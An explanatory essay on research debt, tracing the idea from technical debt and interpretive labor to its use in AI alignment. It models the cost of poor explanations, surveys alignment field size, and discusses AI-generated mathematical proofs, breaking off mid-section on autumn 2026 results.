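# Research debt and its application to AI alignment

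## What research debt means and where the idea came from

Research debt is the explaining and digesting that a field has left undone, which leaves the work to whoever needs the results later. Suppose a doctoral student works for three weeks on a thirty-page paper before she sees that its main idea is a small change to a method she already knows. The author could have shown her the change at a whiteboard in ten minutes, but he never wrote that version down. She has no reason to write it down either, so the next student also spends three weeks on the paper.

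The term comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay published in the machine-learning journal Distill on 22 March 2017. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, wrote most of it, and Shan Carter drew the illustrations. The essay is about research in general and uses mathematics as its main example. It combines two older ideas: programmers' comparison of code to loans, and an anthropologist's term for the work of understanding other people. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, later applied the term to their field.

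### Technical debt

The comparison with a loan goes back to *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on accounting and analysis software for managers of short-term securities. The programmer Ward Cunningham and his team had extended a working prototype bit by bit, rewriting the mature parts many times, and he defended the rewriting with a financial analogy. A team that ships the first version of its code in effect borrows time, even if the code works and satisfies the customer, and it repays the loan by rewriting the code promptly. If it doesn't, every minute that programmers spend on the not-quite-right code counts as interest. Cunningham thought this burden could bring an entire engineering organization to a standstill, after first leaving the programmers as extreme specialists, none of whom can master the whole program.

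In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) gives a numerical example of the interest. A programmer has to add a feature to a program whose modules have a confusing structure. The job takes six days instead of the four it would take with a clear structure, and the two extra days are the interest.

Cunningham used "debt" to mean the gap that opens between a program and its programmers' understanding of the problem. In a 2009 video, which Kim and Wang transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he complained that many bloggers took it to mean code that someone writes badly now and intends to fix later. He had never favored writing code badly. He thought programmers should write code that matches their understanding, even if that understanding is partial. Debt appears when they learn more but leave the code as it was, and the mismatch then keeps getting in the team's way. Jeffries, another programmer,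 commented on the video that understanding moves beyond the design, and that the distance between them is the interest due. Fowler defines debt more loosely, as any internal deficiency that makes a program harder to change.

Cunningham's correction matters more for research than his original analogy, because it implies that careful authors create research debt too, not just careless ones. An author writes the clearest paper she can with the concepts available to her, the field then finds better concepts, and students keep learning the old ones from her paper. Cunningham's advice to programmers also seems to apply to research. Clean code is easier to rework because it shows what its author was thinking, and a paper that is open about its author's incomplete understanding has the same advantage.

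By 2017 the term had already reached machine learning. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued from experience at Google that such systems are quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. "Not all debt is bad, but all debt needs to be serviced," they wrote, and they worried most about hidden debt, because it compounds unnoticed. One of their categories, "abstraction debt," is close to research debt. They argued that machine learning had no basic concept as successful as the relational database, the system of linked tables that most business software uses. Engineers lacked an agreed way to describe even a stream of data, a model or a prediction.

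Olah and Carter briefly mention technical debt in programming and institutional debt in management (the bad practices that build up in an organization as it grows fast), then extend the word "debt" to research. They cite neither Cunningham nor Sculley and colleagues.

### Four forms of research debt

The essay opens by comparing mathematics to a mountain range. A newcomer climbs past everything earlier generations piled up, then adds a few stones at the top, which makes the climb a little longer for the next person. People see this labor as a rite of passage, but Olah and Carter see it as debt, because excellent tutorials, reviews and textbooks could serve as staircases. They divide the debt into four forms, which LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, reproduces on its page about distillation.

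Poor exposition is the plainest of them. An important idea has no good explanation, so every reader has to struggle with it. Lucy Keer, who trained in physics, responded to the essay that June in Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* with an example from undergraduate teaching. Linear algebra, complex analysis and multivariable calculus are visual subjects, she wrote, but courses often rush through them, and students come away with a fragile ability to calculate by rote. The mathematics is settled, but the students lack a patient presentation of it.

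The deeper problem with an undigested idea is that the analogies and ways of thinking that would make it easy do not exist yet, or only a few people know them. The idea may be correct, but it is still rough, as most ideas are at first. Olah and Carter claim that ideas become "radically easier" once people polish them in this way. Keer's example was differential forms, a tool for doing calculus on curved spaces. She knew of a short book that teaches it to second-year engineering students, and she thought students could learn much other advanced mathematics earlier too if people digested it better.

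Bad abstractions and notation are a third form of research debt. Olah and Carter call them the user interface of research and observe that a field often gets stuck with the first version anyone developed. They deliberately use small examples. Physicists fixed the signs of electric charge before they knew about electrons, so an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. Mathematicians defined π as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, although the ratio to its radius would often have been more convenient. A full turn is 2π radians and a quarter turn is π/2, so students have to keep track of a factor of two that the other constant would remove. These conventions don't make any result false, but people have to translate them again and again, and no single researcher can change them.

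Noise, finally, is a property of the whole literature. Olah and Carter compare the researcher's position to standing in the middle of a construction site. She wants one sentence on what a new paper contributes, but has to struggle to find it because the paper is badly explained. Authors add to the noise because the easiest way to reach the few people who would care is to seek everyone's attention, and because institutions reward publishing a lot. Olah and Carter think that experts experience research debt mainly as noise.

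The forms overlap, since poor exposition makes the noise worse, but they call for different remedies. A gifted teacher can repair poor exposition. Digesting an idea takes someone who could have done the research, and changing notation takes agreement among many people. More explanations do not necessarily reduce noise and may add to it. Olah and Carter also suggest that few people try any of this because everyone takes the debt for granted. Readers see mediocre explanations so often that they think no one could do better, and they treat an excellent one as a one-off miracle.

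### Interpretive labor

Olah and Carter call what is missing "interpretive labor", a term from the anthropologist David Graeber. He used it in *Dead zones of the imagination*, his 2006 Malinowski Memorial Lecture, for the work of understanding what other people think and want. The lecture was about bureaucracy and the violence he saw behind it. He argued that in relations that ultimately rest on force, this work falls on the powerless, while the powerful can remain oblivious to much of what goes on around them. An essay of the same name opens his book *The Utopia of Rules* (2015). FASPE, a fellowship programme in professional ethics, summarises its argument: people without power must continually anticipate what those who hold it are thinking and feeling.

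Olah and Carter got the term from *Interpretive Labor* (2015), a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, whom they cite and thank. Van Nostrand wanted a word to use in discussions of sensitive subjects and found nothing online about Graeber's concept. Her version is broader than his and covers both listeners and speakers. A listener does interpretive labor when she strains to follow an accent, and a speaker does it when he changes what he would naturally say to make it easier for the listener. Several of her examples come from technical work. Newcomers to a field have to absorb its jargon, or else the experts have to slow down and explain it. Programmers do interpretive labor when they comment their code, and a programmer who insists that his code documents itself is leaving the labor to others. She also kept a version of Graeber's claim about power, that interpretive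 labor is mostly done by people of lower status for people of higher status.

Olah and Carter keep the trade-off but leave out the politics. An author can work so hard on an explanation that readers never notice the idea was difficult, or can do the minimum and leave them to struggle. The author explains once, but every reader has to understand separately, so the readers' total effort grows with the size of the audience, which Olah and Carter express as a formula. They define research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor."

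The status gradient probably still belongs in the account. A student who cannot follow a famous professor's paper tends to blame herself and keep reading, while a professor who cannot follow a student's paper puts it down. If that is right, the researchers with the most readers are under the least pressure to explain themselves, and debt accumulates in the work that the most people need. This remains a conjecture, since neither Van Nostrand nor Olah and Carter offer evidence on how labor divides in research. Van Nostrand also cautioned in 2018 that her post had mixed two kinds of cases. In some, such as accents, interpretation closes the whole gap, and in others the problem remains even after everyone understands each other. Similarly, a reader may understand a paper perfectly and still not know whether its claims are true. That is a matter of verification debt, the checking that a field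 has yet to do on claims it already relies on.

Research debt is defined in terms of labor, but Olah and Carter do not attribute it to bad writing alone. The deeper trouble, they write, is that people have not digested the ideas, "or, at least," that the public version of the ideas is undigested. Some individuals hold a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has shared, often because journals have no place for it. A field can therefore have research debt on an idea that one of its members understands very well, and a long interview with that person might be enough to clear it. If nobody has the better version, someone has to create it, which is closer to research than to writing.

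Keer wrote in a comment under her post that once she has worked out the intuition behind a piece of mathematics, it abruptly seems obvious and boring. She begins to suspect that everyone else already knew it, and writing it up becomes unpleasant. This is one person's account, but it points to a reason people keep such intuitions private that has nothing to do with laziness or vanity. An idea may stop seeming worth explaining just when someone becomes able to explain it.

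### Distillation

Olah and Carter call the opposite of research debt "research distillation". Distillation in this sense means reworking a result so that others can understand and use it. LessWrong defines it more briefly as taking a complex subject and making it easier to understand. Machine-learning engineers use the same word for an unrelated technique, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Olah and Carter write that good explanations often transform an idea, and that this refinement can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They therefore do not think a field can hand the job to less skilled non-experts.

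Some alignment researchers dislike the word "distillation". In chemistry, distilling a liquid means concentrating it by removing the excess, but a good explanation often adds material. For a dense proof with hardly any English in it, a helpful explanation adds examples, diagrams, the purpose of each step, and more than one way of understanding the hard part. It may be five times as long as the original. One critic proposed "dilution" instead, because he could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but the steps between them were too large for his readers. Others suggested "pedagogy", though someone replied that it also covers matters such as the proper length of a lecture. Others asked why ordinary words like "explaining" and "teaching" would not do.

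The complaint has some substance, because people on LessWrong also use "distillation" to mean compression. The post *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, by a member of the team that runs the site, sketched a process in which users would flag a post that was much too long, or a meandering exchange of comments, and someone would then write a distilled version. This would help reduce noise but do little for an undigested idea, whose explanation may already be too short for anyone to follow.

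### How far the comparison with a loan holds

If research debt is like a loan, the principal is the work of digesting and explaining a result, which somebody has to do once. The interest is the extra time each reader spends until somebody does it. For the student, that was three weeks, minus the hour or two she would have needed with a good explanation. The comparison is sound so far, and it draws attention to lost time that appears in nobody's budget.

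The debt metaphor fits research less well in one respect, because the person who saves time is usually not the one who loses it later. Everyone on Cunningham's small team kept a general knowledge of the whole program, so the people who saved time by shipping early were largely the people who lost it later, and they had a strong reason to repay the debt. When an author saves a month by not explaining a paper, strangers lose time working it out, many of them years afterwards. They have no claim on the author, who often never learns that they exist. Economists would call this an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others, and would ordinarily expect it to lead to too much research debt. This is compatible with the view of Olah and Carter, who think the main obstacle is that diverting energy from new results to distillation is not worthwhile for the individual. They doubt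 that many good researchers want their work to look difficult, though they concede that they may not be cynical enough. The metaphor fits somewhat better for a field as a whole, because most authors are also readers and lose time on other people's unexplained papers.

Research debt and technical debt also differ in how they are cleared. A programmer who rewrites a module replaces the old code, but a better explanation of a theorem leaves the original paper in place. Other papers go on citing the original, and a newcomer may well find it first, so the debt can remain for readers who never hear of the better explanation. Research debt can also lapse, because if nobody ever needs a result, its obscurity does no harm and explaining it would be wasted effort.

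Another reason to accept some debt is that it may be impossible to explain an idea well too early. Cunningham thought it a good idea to rush software out to gain experience with it, provided that the team put what it learned back into the program. He likened planning everything in detail before writing any code to payment "up-front and in-full". Olah and Carter likewise consider it natural for young research ideas to go through a stage of debt, as prototypes do in engineering. A researcher who had to find the best explanation before showing an idea to anyone would miss the conversations that usually produce good explanations. But if the field stops at the first paper, according to Olah and Carter, it becomes harder for researchers to build on each other's work, they specialize to protect themselves, and the field fragments. Cunningham had predicted much the same for programmers in 1992. Olah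 and Carter argue from analogy and experience, and do not measure how much time any field loses in this way.

### How the term reached alignment

Alignment research ranges from mathematical work on what goals and agency are to experiments on trained neural networks. Some of it is published in conference papers, but a good deal is posted on LessWrong and its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum, where authors can publish an idea the day they have it and settle the details in the comments. The posts listed on GreaterWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, an alternative view of the LessWrong page, show how the term arrived. In July 2018 a user's link to Olah and Carter's essay drew two comments. The page's current text dates from August 2020 and quotes the essay at length, and the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* has the same text. In April 2022 a post entitled "Call For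 Distillers" asked for people to explain alignment researchers' mathematics and drew 44 comments. That year, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum also recommended Olah and Carter's essay and its vocabulary to readers there. Many of the later entries on the list explain particular alignment results. The page discusses newcomers and ideas in general and does not claim that alignment is worse off than other fields.

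The more recent term "AI safety debt" describes a different problem. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) uses it to mean the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. Research debt lies in a field's literature, so a field could explain every result perfectly and still build systems with large safety debts.

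## How the cost of a poor explanation grows with its readers

### The formula

A footnote to *Research Debt* gives the formula behind the concept. Olah and Carter imagine N people who are all trying to understand one another. Each person spends *a* hours writing one explanation of her own idea, however many people read it, and *b* hours understanding the idea of each of her N − 1 colleagues. Her total is *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours. In a large group this is very close to *a* + *b*N, which is how Olah and Carter write it.

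Only *b* has a multiplier, so across the whole group the hours people spend explaining grow in proportion to N, while the hours they spend reading grow roughly with N², because each of the N readers has N − 1 ideas to read. Olah and Carter note the similarity to *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which the software engineer Frederick Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Part of his reason was that the number of pairs who have to keep each other informed rises much faster than the number of people.

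If 100 people each spend 10 hours explaining an idea and 5 hours reading each of the others' explanations, each person spends 10 + 99 × 5 = 505 hours, about a quarter of a working year. If everyone spent twice as long explaining, and this halved the time each reader needed, each person would spend 10 more hours explaining but 247.5 fewer hours reading, for a total of 20 + 99 × 2.5 = 267.5 hours.

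In a group of three, the same change raises each person's total from 20 hours to 25, because she spends ten more hours on her own explanation and saves only five on the other two. With five people, the total is 30 hours either way. Extra work on an explanation saves time overall when the time it saves each reader, multiplied by the number of readers, exceeds the extra time it took. Here the two are equal at four readers. Three collaborators who share an office are therefore right to make do with a sketch on a whiteboard, but putting the same sketch unchanged into a paper that hundreds of people need wastes their time.

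Nobody has shown that doubling the effort put into an explanation halves its reading time, and the relation can't hold forever. If it did, the members of the group of 100 should each spend about 70 hours on their explanations, and every reader would then need only 43 minutes per idea. Some ideas surely take longer than that, however well someone explains them. Still, the assumption suggests that the best amount of effort grows with the square root of the number of readers, so it's worth putting about twice as much work into explaining a paper with four times as many readers.

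### Who pays and who gains

These totals assume that everyone changes at once, but an author decides only about her own paper. If one member of the group of 100 doubles her effort and nobody else does, her total rises from 505 hours to 515. Her 99 colleagues save 2.5 hours each, or 247.5 hours together, but she saves nothing herself. If everyone else has already doubled their effort, she spends 267.5 hours if she does the same and only 257.5 if she doesn't. Either way, the careful explanation takes her ten more hours. If everyone reasons this way, the group stays at 505 hours each, although all of its members would prefer 267.5. Economists describe the same problem with public goods such as street lighting, which everybody wants but nobody has a reason to buy alone.

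The imbalance gets worse as the audience grows. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, according to the essay, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours in total. No reader would notice the saved second or thank him for it. An author with three readers, by contrast, finds out when they are stuck because they can ask her questions, and she has a reason to help because she will want the same patience from them next month.

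The calculation leaves out what an author gains from explaining well. More people may use and cite her work. She may also find a gap in her own argument, since, as Olah and Carter point out, failing to explain an idea often means not fully understanding it. They also note that obscurity can benefit authors whose results are dull or don't reproduce, or whose competitors might catch up. The private gains from clarity probably explain why papers are as readable as they are. But for authors to explain as clearly as would be best for the group, these gains would have to grow with the time that strangers save, and nothing in the formula ensures that they do.

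### Why large fields split

Readers can avoid the work of understanding poor explanations by specializing and reading less, and authors do not control this choice. According to Olah and Carter, the size of the field that researchers can maintain depends on how they trade off effort spent explaining against effort spent understanding.

Suppose a researcher can set aside 505 hours for explaining her own idea and reading other people's. With the ordinary explanations of the earlier example, she can keep up with a field of 100. If the field grows to 600, she can follow only about one colleague in six. The members may then split into six specialties of 100 people each, within which everyone can again read everyone else. But only 29,700 of the field's 179,700 pairs of people would share a specialty, so about five pairs in six would no longer follow each other's work. With the better explanations,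 the same 505 hours would cover a field of 195, and the 600 would need little more than three specialties.

A split of this kind may be hard to reverse. An author who writes only for her specialty can use its jargon, which saves time for her and her usual readers. But the jargon makes her work harder for outsiders to understand, so fewer of them try to read it, and she then has even less reason to write for them. The formula exaggerates the pressure to split in one respect, because researchers don't need to understand every colleague's work. They skim and ask around, and one good survey article can replace dozens of papers.

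Research debt is only one reason people specialize. They also specialize because they are good at different things, and because there is more to learn than there used to be. Economists study this last reason as the "burden of knowledge". Their studies deal with the stock of past results, whereas *a* + *b*N counts only colleagues who are all writing at the same time.

### Counting future readers

Most people who need an explanation arrive after it has been written, and the formula doesn't count them. A simple way to include them is to define an explanation's value as the time it saves each reader multiplied by the number of future readers. That number rises if the field is growing and falls as the result goes out of date. This extension is only an illustration and doesn't come from Olah and Carter or any other published source.

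Let *r* be the initial number of readers per year, *g* the rate at which the field grows, and *d* the rate at which the result loses relevance. The yearly readership changes at the rate *g* − *d*. If *d* is larger than *g*, the readership shrinks towards zero, and the total number of future readers is *r*/(*d* − *g*). Both rates compound continuously, so a loss rate of 50% a year leaves about 61% of the relevance after twelve months.

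If an explanation starts with 100 readers a year, its field grows by 20% a year and it loses relevance at 50% a year, it gets 100/0.3, or about 333 readers in total. If it loses relevance at 25% a year, it gets 100/0.05, or 2,000. Halving the rate of obsolescence multiplies the readership by six because growth in the field offsets most of the slower loss. If the explanation took 100 hours to write and saves each reader 2.5 hours, 40 readers save as much time as the writing took. With 333 readers it saves 833 hours, and with 2,000 it saves 5,000.

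The estimate of 2,000 readers is much less reliable than the estimate of 333, because when growth and obsolescence nearly cancel, a small error in either makes a large difference. At 19% growth, the 2,000 falls to 1,667, while the 333 falls only to 323. The longer-lived result also takes 14 years to reach half of its readers, compared with a little over two years for the result that dates quickly.

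Time saved also leaves out part of the value of a better explanation. A reader who would have given up on the original paper saves no time, and may even spend more, but she learns an idea she would otherwise have missed. For difficult work, this may be the larger part of the benefit, but it is harder to count because people who give up on a paper rarely leave a record of it.

### Alignment's readership

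The most detailed published count of possible readers in alignment is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It lists 70 organizations that do technical work on AI safety, which includes alignment and neighboring work such as security and testing. Leaving out three that had closed, McAleese arrived at 604 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one). Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The exponential curve he fitted to the technical staff grows by 21% a year. Using a 2022 model, he had predicted 484 people for 2025.

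If each of the 604 researchers had one idea to explain, reading the other 603 at five hours each would take a researcher 3,015 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. If one in six of them reads a result in a given year, it has about 100 readers. With growth near 20%, alignment is close to the illustration above.

The count is rough, and several of its errors make the field look too small. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. He listed ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, but a commenter from the center put its technical staff at about 18. The commenter added that the list was missing many Chinese groups, as well as researchers who work on safety in places that don't call themselves safety organizations. McAleese agreed that he was using employment at safety organizations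 as a proxy for the size of the field. The growth rate is probably too low as well, because the curve assumes that each organization has had its 2025 staff every year since its founding, so it shows growth only when new organizations are founded. McAleese's totals, about 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26% a year, although some of that increase comes from a more complete list.

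Figures from 2026 suggest a larger field but don't settle its size. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's technical list has 85 people at the first three companies and does not cover xAI. Glass.ai used a much wider definition, which included people who protect users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts, yet those three companies all called its estimates too low without supplying a better number. In October 2026, LinkedIn reported that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. That figure also covers policy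 and product roles, and employers may want many more people than they hire.

Employee headcounts leave out many readers. One estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships that year, more than three times McAleese's technical headcount. Newcomers like these benefit most from a good explanation because they cannot yet fill in missing steps themselves. If the true growth rate of the readership were 40%, the 333 readers in the illustration would become 1,000.

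The average also hides large differences between specialties. Adding up McAleese's list by category gives 122 people in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and eight in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals, beliefs and agency. The list gives each organization a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. It also leaves out independent researchers and counts the ten-person agent foundations work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as having ended in 2024. In a group of 122, doubling *a* and halving *b* cuts each person's total from 615 hours to 322.5. In a group of eight, the total falls only from 45 hours to 37.5, which is hardly worth the effort.

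A small specialty can make up for this if its results last. A theorem about agency remains true when a company replaces its AI model, but a finding about the inside of one network may not carry over to the next. At 20% annual growth, a result that starts with ten readers a year and loses 25% of its relevance annually eventually gets 200 readers, as many as one that starts with 60 and loses 50%. No one has measured either rate for alignment, so these figures only illustrate the choice.

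### What short timelines do to the payoff

This reasoning assumes that there is time for the readers to arrive. Some alignment researchers expect AI systems within a few years to be so capable that alignment work will be useful only if it has already succeeded. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told WIRED it was a consensus that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). That is one former employee's account of what his colleagues think, but anyone who accepts it should ignore later readers, who are most of the readers of a lasting explanation.

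The table shows how many readers arrive before a cutoff, with 100 readers a year at the start and 20% growth as before.

| Readers who arrive within | Relevance lost at 50% a year | Relevance lost at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 150 | 190 |
| 5 years | 259 | 442 |
| 10 years | 317 | 787 |
| No cutoff | 333 | 2,000 |

A two-year cutoff removes a little over half of the readers of a result that dates quickly, and nine in ten readers of one that lasts. Without the cutoff, the lasting result is worth six times as much to explain as the other, but with it, only about a quarter more. Someone unsure of the date can instead add the yearly chance of the cutoff to the yearly rate at which the result loses relevance. A 25% chance each year reduces the lasting result's readers from 2,000 to 333.

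Short timelines therefore change which results are most worth explaining. The lasting theorem with ten readers a year and the finding that dates quickly with 60 would each reach 200 readers in the long run, but within two years the theorem gets 19 and the finding 90. Short timelines do less to weaken the case for distillation itself. Even with two years left, the 100-hour explanation saves its readers between 375 and 475 hours if it appears promptly. It is harder to say whether writing it is a better use of 100 hours than new research, since the people able to write it could usually do the research too.

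The horizon might also lengthen if AI development slowed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in the days after Coxon's resignation. If a slowdown happened, more of the late readers would count again, which would strengthen the case for explaining work that lasts.

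### What researchers have measured

Measuring *b* directly would require giving comparable researchers different explanations of one result and timing how long each researcher takes to reach the same understanding. The two best-known pieces of evidence about scientific writing come from measuring something easier.

In *The Readability of Scientific Texts Is Decreasing over Time*, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2017) measured the readability of 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 in 123 journals, mostly in biology and medicine. They used two standard formulas, Flesch Reading Ease and New Dale–Chall. Both use sentence length, which Flesch combines with the number of syllables per word and New Dale–Chall with the share of words missing from a list of common ones. On both, abstracts became steadily harder to read. The share with a Flesch score below zero, which is harder than the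 level the scale assigns to college graduates, rose from 14% in 1960 to 22% in 2015. The growing number of authors per paper did not account for the trend, but the researchers found that abstracts increasingly used general scientific jargon, words that are common in science but not specific to any one discipline.

If harder abstracts mean harder papers, *b* has been rising in these fields while the number of papers has also grown. The study can't establish that they do, because a formula that counts syllables gives "mitochondria" a bad score even though cell biologists read it easily, and a short, plain sentence can state an idea that is hard to understand. The sample also provides little evidence about mathematics or machine learning, the fields closest to alignment.

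An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) collected 30 papers by 22 economics doctoral students at New Zealand universities, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper. One improved the structure and the other polished the sentences, and they focused mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. Thirty economists and 18 writing experts then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited. No judge saw both versions of a paper or knew that some had been edited.

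The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.6 standard deviations better written, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists rated their overall quality 0.2 standard deviations higher, or 0.4 points. They said they would be 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a conference, from a base of about 59%, and estimated that it was 4.1 percentage points more likely to be published in a good journal, from about 33%. They also seemed less inclined to reject edited papers without review, but that difference could have been due to chance. Editing helped most where the writing had been poor. It raised the writing experts' ratings by about one standard deviation in the worse-written half of the papers and by 0.17 in the better-written half, too little to distinguish from zero.

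The economics was the same in both versions, so clearer prose alone raised the economists' opinion of it. They may have understood the edited papers better, or they may have taken good writing as a sign of a competent author, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, so the experiment also doesn't show how long it would take to understand one properly. The acceptances were hypothetical. In the only earlier experiment of this kind that Feld and colleagues found, from 1980, experts thought less of papers whose conclusions were easier to read. That experiment used four management papers and changed only one section of each, so the newer one deserves more weight. Feld and colleagues also cite a 2021 study that is closer to *b*, in which undergraduates understood scientific abstracts better after researchers had improved the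 writing.

All three experiments, like the readability study, concern prose, and none of them tested digestion. *Writing Matters* deliberately excluded it. Feld and colleagues told the editors to leave the content alone, and the students checked that they had, because otherwise the comparison would have mixed better writing with better economics. Digesting an idea involves deliberately changing the content. An editor might replace the central concept or find an example that makes a proof obvious, which is why the editors at Distill could spend far longer than six hours on an article.

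If an edit in the experiment saved each reader one minute, the paper would need 360 readers to make up for the editors' six hours, and many papers never have that many. The author still has good reason to get her paper edited, because the edit may decide whether a conference accepts it. A month spent reworking the idea itself would help the people who later need to build on it, but a conference judge who spends five minutes on the opening pages might not notice the difference.

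## Why producing a result is not the same as making it understood

The difference between a correct result and one that people can build on is easiest to see in mathematics, because mathematicians agree more than most researchers do about whether a result is correct. In the early 1990s, mathematicians argued in public about what a proof should do besides establishing its theorem, and the same question came back in 2026 when AI systems began to solve famous open problems.

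### Thurston and the field he emptied

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn started the argument in 1993 with "Theoretical Mathematics", an essay in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. Physicists had begun to make striking mathematical claims based on intuition, and Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians to benefit from these claims without lowering their standards. They compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and rigorous proof to experiment. They worried that when a theorist sketches a result and takes full credit for it, others can't tell which parts are reliable and have little reason to fill in the details, so work in the area stops. They proposed that authors label their conjectures as conjectures and share credit with whoever supplies the proof.

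In the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticized William Thurston for announcing a far-reaching theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing the whole proof. They thought his claim had become an obstacle for many researchers. Thurston replied in the same journal in 1994 with "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way of doing it. He discussed the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. He thought the proof was controversial mainly because people also wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem itself.

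Thurston then described his effect on a field he had worked in earlier, the study of foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers that may curve but never cross, a little like the grain in a piece of wood. As a graduate student in the early 1970s and for a few years afterwards, he proved one major theorem about foliations after another. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the field because he was cleaning it out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, although he thought plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained.

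Thurston offered two explanations. He had written his papers in the usual formidable style, for readers who shared his background. Few people did, because the field was young, so a student might read an introduction and give up. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and, because their careers depended on proving theorems, to have some of their own to prove.

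When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead circulated lecture notes, spent years explaining his way of thinking, and left results for others to find, and the field grew. Jaffe and Quinn had complained about this work. Thurston answered that a quick, complete, unreadable proof might have driven mathematicians out of this field too.

Thurston's evidence is his own memory of two fields. In the second, he both explained more and left more for others to prove, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. If young mathematicians left foliations mainly because he was proving all the theorems himself, clearer papers would have helped less than he hoped. Still, they left even though his papers on foliations contained proofs, so Jaffe and Quinn had found only one way for an area of research to die out.

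### Proving, checking and digesting

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it. He expects AI to change the relative effort these stages take. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view that when ideas take almost no effort to produce, verification becomes the bottleneck. Tao compared mathematics to genetics, which went from a shortage of data to a flood of it, in the transcript of his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*. He said mathematicians had lived with a scarcity of proofs for millennia and were entering a similar era of change. According to a Hacker News commenter's summary of another of his talks, Tao also said that generating and verifying proofs is only half the work. People also have to make a proof readable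 and then add it to the standard body of knowledge that later mathematics builds on.

Generation produces an argument that may or may not hold. Verification justifies relying on the conclusion, so people can use the theorem in their own proofs even if they never read the argument. After digestion, they can also say which step matters most, where else it might apply and what to try if it fails.

An example shows how a proof can pass the second stage without reaching the third. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². For instance, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. In one proof, if this holds for the first *n* odd numbers, then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Since it holds for *n* = 1, it holds for every *n*. A student can check every step and still have no idea why odd numbers add up to squares. Another proof starts with a single dot, wraps an L-shaped border of three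 dots around it to make a two-by-two square, adds a border of five to make a three-by-three square, and so on. A student who has seen the borders can guess that cubes are built up in a similar way. A four-by-four-by-four cube has layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 blocks, which add up to 64, or 4³. The algebra is just as valid as the picture, but it gives her less reason to look for these layers.

Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which they can spell out every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel tests each step against basic logical axioms and rejects any gap. Because the kernel checks steps individually, it does not distinguish a brilliant step from routine ones, and it will accept a long detour that contributes nothing to the proof.

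Digesting a result requires distinctions that this check ignores. Building on Thurston, Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a satisfying argument comes with a causal story of how the assumptions lead to the conclusion, which parts mattered most, and which were new or merely technical. The formal rules of logic include none of this. The story also makes a proof more robust to errors. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but a reader who knows the strategy can often repair the step and keep the rest.

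Until recently, mathematicians could mostly ignore the difference between the stages. A person who found a proof usually understood it, and a colleague who wanted to check it had to follow the reasoning. Klowden and Tao expected AI to make it possible to find and check proofs without understanding them. They still thought a fully autonomous system couldn't prove deep conjectures, a judgment that OpenAI's results made outdated within the year.

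### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* to have solved a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. In the company's proof, the flow develops a singularity in finite time, meaning a point at which the equations stop making sense. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript together with a Lean version.

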